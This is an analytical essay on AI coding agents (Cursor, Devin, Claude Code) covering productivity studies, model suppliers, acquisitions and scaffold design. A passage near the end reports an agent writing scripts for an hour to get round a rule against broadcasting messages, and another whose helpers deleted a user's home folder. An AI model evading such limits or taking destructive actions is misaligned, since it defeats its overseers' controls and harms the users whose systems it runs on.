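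Eight organisations is a small comparison group, and a merged change may be large or trivial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in the same month and may account for part of the gain, unless the other eight organisations benefited as much from it through other tools. Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, was also cautious about the result. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) quotes him as saying that there is not yet a "single definitive metric" for AI's economic effect on software engineering.

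For each additional 6.6 years of experience, developers accepted the agent's code 6 percent more often, and they were more likely to ask for a plan first. With the older autocomplete tools, beginners accepted more suggestions than experienced developers did.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study of open-source projects, reports a less encouraging result. The team searched GitHub for the configuration files that projects create when they start to use Cursor, and found 806 projects with an adoption date for each. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that never created such a file, and compared the two groups month by month until August 2025.

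In the first month after adopting Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Over the whole period, they added about 29 percent more lines, and the number of separate changes did not rise significantly. The side effects lasted longer. Automatic checks raised 30 percent more warnings about the code, and its complexity, a measure of how hard it is for a person to follow, rose by 42 percent. Much of this came from the projects growing larger, but when He and colleagues allowed for size, complexity was still 9 percent higher.

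He and colleagues tested whether messier code, which slows later work, explained the lost speed. They estimated that code complexity would have had to rise by about 300 percent to cancel the gain, far more than it did. They think it more likely that developers got excited, became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Projects whose members kept updating their Cursor configuration kept more of the speed. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, and a volunteer can drop a tool at any time, whereas an employee whose company has paid for it may be expected to keep using it.

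METR's trial from the same period went further and found that AI slowed people down. It gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used Cursor, and tasks took 19 percent longer. A follow-up gave less reliable results because developers were selective about which tasks they put into the study. METR (2026) suggests shorter experiments and higher pay as remedies.

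The three results are compatible if the benefit depends on who uses the agent and on how output is counted. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that those who had moved through all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, recorded 180 percent more changes to code. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and the gain fell to 30 percent for measures closer to the final output. People still have to review, test and release what the agent writes, and a better model doesn't by itself speed up that work.

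### Four to six weeks before harder work

Sarkar also worked with Anysphere to study how people who already use Cursor respond to a stronger model. Melas-Kyriazi describes the study in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, on Cursor's website. The study covered 500 companies that used Cursor from July 2025 to March 2026, a period that included the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Weekly messages per user rose by 44 percent. At first, developers gave the better models more of the kinds of work they already delegated. They began to delegate more complex work four to six weeks later.

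This is one of the few direct measurements of the learning stage of the adoption lag. These developers already had the model on their menu and their employer's permission to use it, and they took a little less than the eight weeks assumed in the hypothetical example. Melas-Kyriazi suggests that they needed time to find out what the model could do and their companies needed time to reorganise the work.

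The real lag may have been longer. Over the whole period, messages about complex work rose by 68 percent, against 22 percent for simple work. Most of the growth in complex work came in the last six weeks, at least ten weeks after the release of Opus 4.5, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by then. Either developers took more than ten weeks to trust the November models with complex work, or a newer model caused the growth. The study also had no comparison group, because every company in it had Cursor, and it measured how often people used the agent, not the quality of the work.

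Cursor's revenue roughly quadrupled between July 2025 and February 2026, and the extra messages account for only a small part of that growth. If users everywhere behaved like those in the study, the extra messages would have multiplied revenue by at most 1.44. The remaining factor of about 2.8 came from new customers, or from messages that set off longer and more expensive work.

According to Cursor's own figures from mid-2026, the most engaged tenth of users consumed nearly two thirds of all tokens. On 29 June, 81 percent of this group had an agent hand parts of a job to other agents, compared with 15 percent of users in the middle of the range. Both groups had the same software and menu. A prepared company can deliver a model to all its users in a day, but only a minority seem to learn quickly how to use most of what the model can do.

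### Suppliers with rival products

Anysphere bought its strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which could both sell coding tools to the same programmers. Bao (鲍), in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how Anthropic became a competitor. An employee familiar with the figures said that Cursor had at one point supplied 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Before Anthropic launched its own agent, Claude Code, its executives privately assured Cursor's managers that the agent was more of a research project than a major product. By February 2026 Claude Code had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor.

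A model developer that competes with its customers has three advantages over them. It pays only what the model costs to run, while they pay the list price. It knows what the next model will be able to do. It can also cut off their access, as Anthropic did to Windsurf, another AI code editor, while Windsurf was negotiating its sale. The difference in price probably mattered most to Anysphere, which had a negative gross margin for a long time because it spent more on serving its own customers than they paid.

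The model developer also takes a risk, because a customer with many users can switch them to another developer's model, though this is a threat only while a model of similar quality exists elsewhere. Programmers who wanted Anthropic's models could also get them directly from Anthropic, and many announced on social media that they were leaving Cursor for Claude Code.

### Composer

On 5 January 2026, Truell called an emergency meeting of the whole company and said that Cursor had to build its own models. It had already released a coding model, Composer, in October 2025. After the meeting, Cursor put far more effort into Composer, building on Kimi, the downloadable model that Harvey later used for Tenet. Cursor said that it did more than 85 percent of the work behind Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, and that Kimi contributed only a small part of the result. Developers liked Composer mainly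 because it was fast and cheap.

Anysphere had a record of what programmers ask for, which a new model developer would lack. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company kept rewriting CursorBench to match those requests. By the third version, the typical task was more than twice as large as in the first, because users had begun to give agents long-running commands, experiments to watch and data to analyse. A benchmark like this becomes outdated as soon as users change their habits, and a company with a popular editor can see the change as it happens. Cursor's data was valuable to other developers for the same reason. Elon Musk said that recent versions of Grok had improved markedly after training on a large amount of Cursor data.

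### The sale to SpaceX

Even with Composer, Anysphere still needed computing power, and it could not afford as much as its suppliers could. In April 2026 Anysphere announced a partnership with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had by then absorbed xAI, the developer of Grok. SpaceX got the right to buy Anysphere for $60 billion. If SpaceX chose not to, it would pay $10 billion and supply computing power, Bao reported.

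SpaceX used the option, telling American regulators on 16 June that it would buy the company entirely with its own shares (Daily Sabah, *Fresh off IPO, SpaceX to buy AI coding platform Cursor for $60B*). Days earlier, SpaceX had raised $75 billion in the largest stock market listing in history (CBS News, *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion*). The purchase took effect on 14 August, making Anysphere a wholly owned subsidiary (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). The price was about 20 times Cursor's annualised revenue at the end of April. Cursor said it would use SpaceX's chips to build models that were stronger and cheaper to run (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*).

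The sale to SpaceX gave Cursor the computing power it needed but made its supply of models less secure. On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would end Cursor's contract, and proposed 12 November as the last day. This gave Cursor's users 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI says it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

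Truell played down the loss, saying that OpenAI's models handled only 5 percent of Cursor's AI traffic (Hart 2026, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*). But according to Simplify's summary of a Wired report, Cursor was among OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of 2026, and OpenAI expected more than $1 billion a year from it. Cursor could hardly have spent $1 billion on 5 percent of its traffic when its whole revenue was a few billion. The 5 percent may be a share of a total that includes the huge number of small autocomplete requests Cursor's own model answers, or many users may have stopped using OpenAI's models between January and September.

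Cursor still offered other models, including Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division and released in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). But in Cursor's November ranking, its new owner's best model, Grok 4.7, came seventh with 46 percent, behind four models from Google and two from Anthropic. The ranking included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but none of the GPT-6 models that OpenAI was selling by then. A programmer who wanted a GPT-6 model in a finished coding tool had good reason to look beyond Cursor.

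## Devin: an agent sold early and rebuilt for each stronger model

People who use Cursor sit in front of their code and accept or reject what the model writes. In early 2024 the San Francisco startup Cognition proposed to remove most of that supervision with Devin, an agent that would take a job, work on it alone on a computer in the cloud and return finished code. The models of 2024 could seldom do this, but Cognition sold Devin anyway. It has since changed the model inside Devin many times and rewritten much of the software around the model, so Devin's history is also evidence of how much of that software remains useful when a stronger model arrives.

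### The launch score and the Upwork video

Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, announced Devin on 12 March 2024 in a post titled *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*. Devin had a command line, a code editor and a web browser on a computer sealed off from the customer's machines. Wu wrote that it could carry out engineering jobs requiring thousands of decisions. The main evidence was a score on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problem reports from open-source projects. For each report, an agent has to change the project's code so that tests it has not seen will pass.

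To save time, Cognition ran Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark's problems, 570 in all, according to its *SWE-bench technical report*. When Devin stopped, Cognition restored the project's test files in case Devin had altered them, applied Devin's other changes and ran the tests. Devin had fixed 79 of the problems, or 13.86 percent. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about three percentage points either way.

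The best earlier score without help was 1.96 percent. Contrary Research gives higher figures for some older models, such as 4.8 percent for Claude 2, but researchers had told those models which files to edit, and Devin had to find them. Devin was about seven times better than anything before it and still failed six times in seven. No model on sale was anywhere near seven times better than GPT-4, so most of the gain probably came from letting a model run code, read the errors and try again. (Later models usually report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset with fewer broken tests, so their percentages are not comparable with Devin's.)

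Wu also wrote that Devin had completed real jobs on Upwork, a freelancing site, and Cognition published a video of one. In April 2024 Carl Brown, a programmer with the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job advert. The customer had asked for instructions on how to run a road-damage detection model on a rented Amazon computer. Devin ran the model instead, and some of the bugs it fixed on camera were in files it had written itself. Brown did the job in about half an hour, while the timestamps in Devin's session covered many hours. The recording was genuine, like the AutoGPT videos, but it did not show an agent earning money by doing what a customer had asked.

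### Three successes in 20 tasks

Cognition put Devin on general sale in December 2024. An engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, who blogs as tuliren, subscribed on the first day and gave it ten tasks on the company's chat application. In *Testing Devin*, tuliren (2024) reported that it completed the simplest task and part of another. The ten attempts cost $212.

Answer.AI, an independent research lab, used Devin for a month. According to *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), Devin failed at 14 of its 20 tasks, succeeded at 3 and had inconclusive results on 3. Two of the three successes came at the start, so the team's first impression was much better than its later experience. Devin sometimes invented features that did not exist. Twenty tasks is a small sample, so the true success rate could have been anywhere from about 5 to 36 percent, but even 36 percent is low for a product marketed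 as a software engineer.

The team found no pattern that would have let it predict which tasks would work. Devin could connect two web services and build a working application, then get stuck on something that looked easier. An agent that fails unpredictably can take more time than it saves. Suppose a task takes a programmer an hour by hand, and briefing the agent and checking its work takes 15 minutes. If the agent succeeds 15 percent of the time, the programmer spends those 15 minutes on every task and a full hour on the 85 percent that fail, an average of 66 minutes. The agent breaks even at a 25 percent success rate, and if it succeeds two thirds of the time, the average falls to 35 minutes. Answer.AI's staff did worse than this estimate because they also spent hours trying to rescue failed attempts.

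Devin is much more useful to a customer who can guess which tasks it will complete. tuliren was disappointed when testing Devin but had become a contented subscriber by April 2025. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months*, tuliren (2025) judged it to be worth three to five interns per engineer. The engineer still had to finish Devin's work, which limited how much anyone could delegate. Devin also still failed when a task became slightly more complex, and even on routine chores such as upgrading a code-checking tool. Even so, tuliren had also bought it for personal projects, at $500 a month. Cognition had improved Devin during those four months, so learning which tasks to give it explains only part of tuliren's change of opinion.

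Cognition had been making a similar judgment about which tasks to attempt. In a 2025 talk, written up by the conference organiser AI Engineer, Wu said that the early Devin concentrated on migrations, where a company applies the same change across thousands of files, such as moving to a newer version of a programming language. Each edit stays inside one file, the rules don't change and a program can check the result. Customers wrote the steps in a document called a Playbook, which Devin had to follow.

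Errors don't compound in this kind of work as they did in AutoGPT's. If an agent gets 95 percent of 10,000 files right and an automatic check finds the rest, a person has 500 files to repair instead of 10,000 to write. Cognition could therefore sell Devin for this work while it waited for a model that could do the jobs in its launch post. Kite, which also had a working product, never found a version of it that customers would pay for.

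### Claude Sonnet 3.6

Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name in October 2024, and users began calling it Sonnet 3.6. Wu said in Anthropic's *Building an autonomous AI engineer*, a customer interview, that the model produced the biggest leap Cognition had seen on its tests, and that the number of pull requests merged each week rose 3.5 times. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, attributed the gains to Sonnet 3.6 being the first model that could reliably use one tool after another and keep track of a task with several steps.

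Wu's 3.5-fold figure was about Cognition's own engineers, though Anthropic prints it at the top of its page as if it described Devin in general. Those engineers had built Devin, knew what to ask of it and had probably set it up for their own code. Cognition has not published the number it started from, so 3.5 times that number may still be small. The trials at Liquid AI and Answer.AI began within a few months of Sonnet 3.6's release, and Devin failed most of them. A stronger model seems to have helped people who already knew the product long before it helped new customers.

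Devin improved more slowly over the following year, but the gains reached customers. According to *Devin's 2025 performance review*, an article on the website of Cognition's partner WWT, the merge rate for Devin's pull requests doubled during the year, partly because Devin had become much better at understanding large codebases. The article promotes the product and doesn't separate the effect of new models from that of new software.

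### Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that hurried

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, and Cognition offered it in Devin the same day. Marcu (2025) wrote in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* that the company had been testing the model for a few days. Marcu reported that planning performance rose by 18 percent and scores on end-to-end tests, in which Devin does a whole job, by 12 percent, the biggest jump since Sonnet 3.6, but did not say whether these were relative gains or percentage points. Anthropic repeated the figures as a customer's endorsement in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*.

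Cognition's engineers had to redesign Devin to get these gains, because Sonnet 4.5 behaved too differently from the model it replaced to be swapped in directly. Kellogg (2025) summarised the reasons in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, a thread posted when the redesign came out. The first was how the model handled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Sonnet 4.5 tracked how full the window was and summarised its work aggressively as the window filled up. It also wrote notes to files without being asked. Devin already had software to decide what to keep, what to compress and when, so the model and the scaffold were now doing the same job.

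Sonnet 4.5 also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, according to Fischerafael's essay *The model that learned to worry*. Its estimates were oddly precise, and they led it to hurry and take shortcuts when it had plenty of room. Anthropic's engineers had to work around this "context anxiety" in their own scaffold too.

Cognition stopped the model from hurrying by turning on a test version with a window of a million tokens and letting Devin use only the first 200,000, so that plenty of space always appeared to remain. Cognition also tried replacing Devin's memory software with the model's own notes, but kept the software because the notes left out details the model needed later.

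Cognition released the rebuilt Devin as a preview, saying it was twice as fast as the old version and 12 percent better on the company's "Junior Developer" tests. It kept the old version available for anyone who preferred it, so customers could use the new model on release day without giving up a product that worked.

The fix for the hurrying may not have been useful for long, since Opus 4.5, released two months later, did not hurry in Anthropic's scaffold. Cognition had seen something similar with its prompts. In 2024 many developers told models to "think out loud" before answering, which helped the models of the time. When OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it replies, Cognition found that it often did better when asked only for the final answer. Cognition's *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* adds that o1 needed denser background information than earlier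 models. The fix for the hurrying and the "think out loud" prompt were both compensating parts, and the o1 case shows that keeping such a part can lower the quality of the results.

### Cognition at the end of 2026

Cognition's founders had bet that agents would work in the cloud for hours at a time. Alberti said that before Claude Fable 5, an agent could stay on task for a few minutes, perhaps an hour. He told Devin, running on Fable 5, to keep going until he woke up, and found that it had made real progress for eight hours. Fable 5 scored about 30 percent on the hardest part of FrontierCode, Cognition's test of whether code is good enough to keep, up from about 10 percent for the previous Opus model. Alberti said the full version of the founding bet was now viable. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, 27 months after Wu's launch post.

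The table shows the annualised revenue Cognition reported with each of its last four funding rounds. The 2025 figures are from SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cognition more than doubles valuation in new $1B+ round* (2026) and Cognition. The later figures are from Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026), *Do it all with Devin* (2026) and announcement of its December round (2026).

| Date | Annualised revenue | Valuation |
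|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $73 million | $10.2 billion (in September) |
| May 2026 | $492 million | $26 billion |
| September 2026 | almost $900 million | $48 billion |
| December 2026 | over $1.4 billion | $78 billion |

Cognition raised more than $6 billion in 2026, as Rojas (2026) calculated in *Cognition raises over $3 billion, triples valuation to $78 billion*. Part of the growth before May came from its purchase of the code editor Windsurf in July 2025.

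Revenue grew by roughly 19 percent a month up to May 2026, 19 percent from May to September and 17 percent from September to December. A rush of customers to Devin because of Fable 5 should have raised the May-to-September rate, but growth stayed about the same. One likely reason is that large companies adopt such a product only as fast as their contracts and training allow. Still, keeping up similar percentage growth on a much larger base is unusual, and better models may have sustained it.

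The number of Devin's pull requests that people merge each day rose 95 percent between September and December, while Cognition's revenue rose about 56 percent. The company therefore earned roughly a fifth less per merged pull request, though some of its revenue comes from other products. Cognition also said it had made Devin's sessions up to 40 percent more cost-efficient, which would allow lower bills. About a fifth of sessions now involve security work.

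Citi has deployed Devin to 14,000 engineers. Like the licence counts for Harvey and CoCounsel, that figure measures how many people have access, not how many use it on a normal day.

### How much of a scaffold a stronger model makes unnecessary

Cognition's experience could be peculiar to one company, so it helps to compare it with tests that change the model and the scaffold separately. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published results on SWE-bench Verified, in which two scaffolds gained about 24 points from better models without being redesigned. SWE-agent with added tools rose from 49.0 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2 percent with Claude Opus 4. Mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of code, rose from 52.8 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8 percent with Opus 4.5.

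Guo and colleagues also report that the choice of scaffold matters less for strong models, but their comparison mixes two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Six scaffolds scored from 33.6 to 53.6 percent with that model, a spread of 20 points, while three scored from 73.2 to 77.6 percent with Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. The lowest of the six scores came from the June 2024 version of Sonnet, and at least some of the others came from the improved October version. Without the lowest score, the spread is 4.6 points, about the same as for the Opus models.

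A fairer comparison uses the same model in the tiny mini-SWE-agent and in the best of the fuller open-source scaffolds. The scores below all come from the same survey.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Best fuller scaffold | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 |

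The advantage of the fuller scaffold shrinks with each model, which agrees with what Hu and colleagues found on bug repair. The teams behind these entries used different settings, however. With less time to reason, Opus 4.5 scored 74.4 percent in mini-SWE-agent, which would make the last difference 3.2 points. Some narrowing is also to be expected, because a model that already solves three quarters of the tasks leaves less for any scaffold to add.

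Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, ran a more controlled experiment. They used MLE-bench, a set of past data-science competitions in which an agent has to train a prediction model. An agent earns a medal if its entry would have won one against the human competitors. They gave every version the same hardware and time limit, and used the downloadable Chinese model GLM-5.2 for most of the tests. They then added one kind of scaffolding at a time:

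1. They compared a model that could only write a script and receive error messages with one that could open files and run commands itself. This made the largest difference of all, and even a smaller model, Google's Gemma 4, benefited.
2. They tried four strategies for choosing which earlier attempt to improve next. The best and worst differed by 2.7 percentile points, which is within the range of chance.
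3. They removed the search strategy and let one agent work for 24 hours as it saw fit, with a few tools for submitting entries and running jobs in the background. This version won the most medals.
4. They added more agents. The single agent won medals in 55.7 percent of attempts. With helpers to delegate to, the figure was 45.2 percent, and with three agents working in parallel it was 52.4. When those three could also send each other messages, it fell to 33.3.

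The single agent also did at least as well as four published systems designed for this kind of work. With GLM-5.2 it won medals in 62.5 percent of the competitions, against 47.1 percent for the best of the four. The one exception was a version of Gemma 4, which got a higher average score with MLEvolve, an elaborate system, though the difference was too small to be sure of. Elaborate systems may therefore still help a company limited to a weak model, even though a company with a strong one should drop them.

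The simple single-agent design sent its whole growing history back to the model at every turn, so a run cost about $12 in model fees, six times as much as the cheapest agent-based rival. Hardware cost more than the model fees for either agent. The competitions are public, so a model may have seen solutions in training.

People who build coding agents describe the same thing. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 of them at 12 organisations between February and May 2026 and surveyed 80 more. One said the fallbacks the team had written for a weaker model "turned into shackles" once the model improved. Another said a design pattern in use today may later turn out to be a mistake. Several had seen a product get better or worse when they had changed nothing, because the model's developer had updated the model.

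### Cases where the scaffold still decides the result

The evidence is less clear outside bug repair. Guo and colleagues also examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs, where 20 models had results in at least three scaffolds. The typical model's score varied by 13.6 points depending on the scaffold. Scores for the strongest models varied too, with Claude Opus 4.6 ranging from 58.0 to 76.4 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4 to 80.2. For comparison, moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 in the same scaffold added 18.8 points.

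Some of this range comes from heavier use of the model, which customers might not want to pay for. The scaffold that did best with Opus 4.6 sent the model nearly ten times as much text per attempt as a plainer one. Teams also build scaffolds with this test in mind, and the range widens as more teams try.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They gave agents the code and data from 39 scientific papers and asked them to reproduce a result from each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded on 94.9 percent in the company's own coding agent, Codex CLI, but on only 51.3 percent in CORE-Agent, an open scaffold. Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent, where it got every task right, than in OpenCode, where it got 82.1 percent.

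The CORE-Agent scaffold encouraged a habit that caused much of GPT-5.4's trouble. The model tried to read the answer off a picture of a chart in 56 percent of runs with CORE-Agent, compared with 1 percent in Codex CLI, where it used the numbers the code printed. Nadgir and colleagues also found that agents succeeded 95 percent of the time when they repaired the original code and 68 percent of the time when they gave up on it and wrote their own.

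A model does not always work best in its developer's scaffold. Kellogg suspected that Anthropic had trained the habits of Claude Code, its own agent with a deliberately small scaffold, into Sonnet 4.5. But Opus 4.6 did worse in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, and it also got its lowest Terminal-Bench score in Claude Code. A company has to test a model and scaffold together rather than rely on who made the scaffold.

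*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) showed that small changes to an agent's instructions and the script running it can raise its scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Changing one instruction, so that the agent would stop and report when it got into difficulty, raised scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points. A simple script then continued the session and reminded the agent of its goal. An agent built specially for these games still did better. Having the script restart each lost game closed 34 to 60 percent of the remaining gap, although the agent already had the information that a restart was required. These agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so even strong models failed to act reliably on information they had.

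These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a strong model can gain little from more scaffolding and still do badly in the wrong scaffold. Brilliantov and colleagues tested whether extra layers help a model that already has a good scaffold. Their plain agent ran inside OpenCode, which Hu and colleagues had counted as a full product. Nadgir and colleagues swapped one whole scaffold for another.

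### The parts that last

The most durable part of Devin is also the simplest, the computer it works on. Devin had a command line, files and a browser at launch, and in the experiment by Brilliantov and colleagues, this kind of access mattered more than anything added later. Wu said Cognition has still had to rebuild its virtual machines (the temporary computers that Devin uses) many times, because each one has to start quickly with the customer's latest code and the right supporting software already installed.

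One builder interviewed by Lyu and colleagues expected three other tasks to still matter after the next model: managing the model's context, compressing long histories and checking results quickly. Cognition kept its memory software after Sonnet 4.5 began writing its own notes, which fits the first two. Hu and colleagues found that compressing an agent's history lowered its scores, so agents can continue to need compression even when a particular way of doing it makes them worse. It is also easy to read too much into a successful check.

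Limits on what an agent may do become more important as the model improves. One interviewee described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way round a rule against broadcasting messages. A weaker model would probably have given up sooner. In another incident, an agent started several thousand helpers, which lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home folder. Four fifths of the builders surveyed rated it effective to enforce such limits outside the model's instructions, for example by intercepting a command before it runs.

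A company can also reuse its own product tests from one model to the next, which makes a quick switch possible. Cognition has separate tests for editing a file, finding the right files and doing a whole job. Walden Yan, its co-founder and product chief, said the company usually switches on the first day if a new Claude model is strictly better on these tests. But some models have done well on the tests and then disappointed Cognition's engineers, so its best programmers also use each new model for a day of real work. Alberti summarized this as "we trust no eval". In interviews by Lyu and colleagues, 18 of 20 people likewise said they lacked a trustworthy sign of whether an agent's work was good.

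In the hypothetical example of the adoption lag, a prepared company had one week to connect a new model. Cognition took a few days with Sonnet 4.5 because it had early access and a large staff. Wu said that every change of model requires changes to the prompts, the tools, the memory and the monitoring that detects when Devin has gone off course, and that 50 to 70 engineers work on this. If each engineer costs $300,000 a year (a guess), the total is $15 million to $21 million, which is little more than 1 percent of Cognition's annualised revenue in December 2026 but would have been over a fifth in June 2025. StackBlitz could not staff such a team for Bolt and now depends on Anthropic to maintain the scaffold as well as to supply the model.

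## Claude Code: a coding agent designed for a later model

When StackBlitz stopped maintaining its own agent, it switched to a kit based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Casetext, StackBlitz, Anysphere and Cognition all built on other companies' models and relied on those companies for early access to new ones. Anthropic trains its own model, lets its staff test it before release and sets its price, so it should find it easiest to build a product before the model is ready. A year after launch, Claude Code had annualised revenue of about $2.5 billion. But chance played a large part in its design, and many users took weeks to notice the model that made it famous.

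### A program for learning the API

Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 from Meta, where he had been a principal engineer. He wrote a small chat program to learn Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs call the model. Nobody had asked him to write a coding tool. He ran the program in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, so he wouldn't have to design a screen.

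He then gave the model one tool, adapted from an example in Anthropic's documentation, that let it run commands on his computer. When he asked what music he was listening to, the model wrote a short script in AppleScript, a language he did not know, to look up the answer in his music player. He recalled in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that he posted a video of this on the company's chat service and got two reactions.

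The prototype was poor at writing code, and Cherny described the model it used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as "fancy autocomplete". His colleagues used the tool mostly to run Git (which records changes to code), manage servers and write small tests, where a mistake did little harm. Even so, when Anthropic's engineers got a version in November 2024, 20% of them used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth, according to *How Claude Code is built* (Gergely, 2025), an issue of the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Cherny whether he was forcing people to use it. Staff debated whether to release it or keep it for themselves.

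Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview on 24 February 2025. At the time it wrote perhaps 10 percent of Cherny's code, and he typed most of the rest by hand. General release followed on 22 May, the same day as Claude Opus 4, which could fix far more real bugs than the models of the previous autumn. Use grew more than tenfold in three months, and by September annualised revenue was over $500 million. The growth was not due to Opus 4 alone, because the May release also made Claude Code a supported product, which many companies wait for.

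### The model six months away

In *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, an episode of the Lightcone podcast that the startup investor Y Combinator published on 17 February 2026, Cherny said that Anthropic builds for "the model six months from now". He advised founders to do the same by finding a job that models do badly today, building for it and waiting. A company that designs for the current model may find customers sooner, but he expected it to lose them to one that had designed for the next model.

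Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, wrote that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had crossed an "invisible capability line", beyond which many harder coding problems became solvable.

Cherny also treats any scaffolding his team builds as technical debt, meaning work that someone will later have to undo. He told Lightcone that scaffolding might improve a model's results by 10 to 20 percent, but that the next model then wipes out the gain. His team can therefore build the scaffolding now or wait a couple of months and get the same improvement from the next model. A framed copy of *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, hangs near the team's desks. Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods into which people have built their own knowledge.

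Building now is sometimes better than waiting for the next model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. A part that took two weeks to build would have been useful for the other eight, long enough to justify the work if customers were choosing between rival products during that time.

The figure of six months was also too short for Claude Code itself. Cherny said that Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, was the model that began writing all of his code. It came 14 months after his prototype and nine months after the public launch. A startup that had raised only enough money for six months would have closed first. (In June 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that he had written no code by hand for about eight months, which would date the change to October, slightly before Opus 4.5.)

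Claude Code was useful before better models arrived because people already wanted help with Git and servers. It met tianpan.co's condition for building early, which is that the product must work on a model already on sale. Cherny admitted that the bet on better coding had not been obvious and that about half of his ideas are bad. He is also explaining the success of his own product, so his rule is subject to survivorship bias.

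### A short loop and half a million lines

Claude Code runs much the same loop as AutoGPT, but with better models. The programmer opens it in a project's folder and types a request, and Claude Code adds the contents of CLAUDE.md, a text file where the project's programmers keep their rules. It works on the programmer's computer and asks for permission before each action, unless the programmer has already allowed that kind. On a large job, the model can start more copies of Claude Code, each with a fresh history, and give them parts of the work.

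Cursor indexes a project so that it can give the model the relevant passages. Claude Code mostly has the model find them with ordinary commands, which works only if the model searches well. The team also wrote the program in the TypeScript language with the React toolkit, both of which Claude already knew well, so that Claude could write much of it.

Some features started as user habits the team noticed. People were keeping notes in text files for the model to read, and this became CLAUDE.md. Others were asking the model to plan a change without writing code. On a Sunday night, Cherny spent half an hour turning that into plan mode, which adds one sentence to the instructions to ask the model not to code yet. By February 2026 he was starting about 80 percent of his sessions in plan mode, and he already expected better models to make it unnecessary.

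Removing such parts can be harder than adding them. Claude Code used to list each file the model read, so users could catch it going in the wrong direction. Once the model became more reliable, the team replaced the list with a short summary. Anthropic's staff tested the change for a month, but outside users, who did not yet trust the model as much as its developers did, objected. The team then added a setting that restored the details.

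Cherny said in February that no part of Claude Code had existed six months earlier. The rewriting continued with later models. In July 2026 Willison reported that Anthropic had recently cut Claude Code's standing instructions by 80 percent. Worked examples had stopped helping the newest models, and long lists of things not to do could make their results worse. The permissions system grew instead, and Gergely describes it as the most complex part of the program. It matters because an agent running on someone's computer can permanently delete files.

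Gergely also calls Claude Code a lightweight shell around the model, which is true only of the loop. After Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code, neuzhou counted 1,903 files in it (*I Read Claude Code's 510K Lines of Source Code*). The loop is in one file of 1,729 lines, about 0.3 percent of the code. Before each call to the model, the loop trims the history in up to four stages. A product that thousands of companies can rely on still takes a great deal of software, though a simple agent may be easy to write.

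Anthropic can replace so much code because the agent writes most of it. In September 2025, about a dozen engineers were making 60 to 100 internal releases a day and about one public release a day. Cherny tried around 20 versions of the to-do list feature in two days.

### The winter of 2025 to 2026

Anthropic made Opus 4.5 available in Claude Code on the day it released the model, whereas the prepared company in the hypothetical example of the adoption lag needed a week to connect a new one. Yet Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who had used coding agents heavily for months, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* that the improvement seemed to arrive at least weeks after the release.

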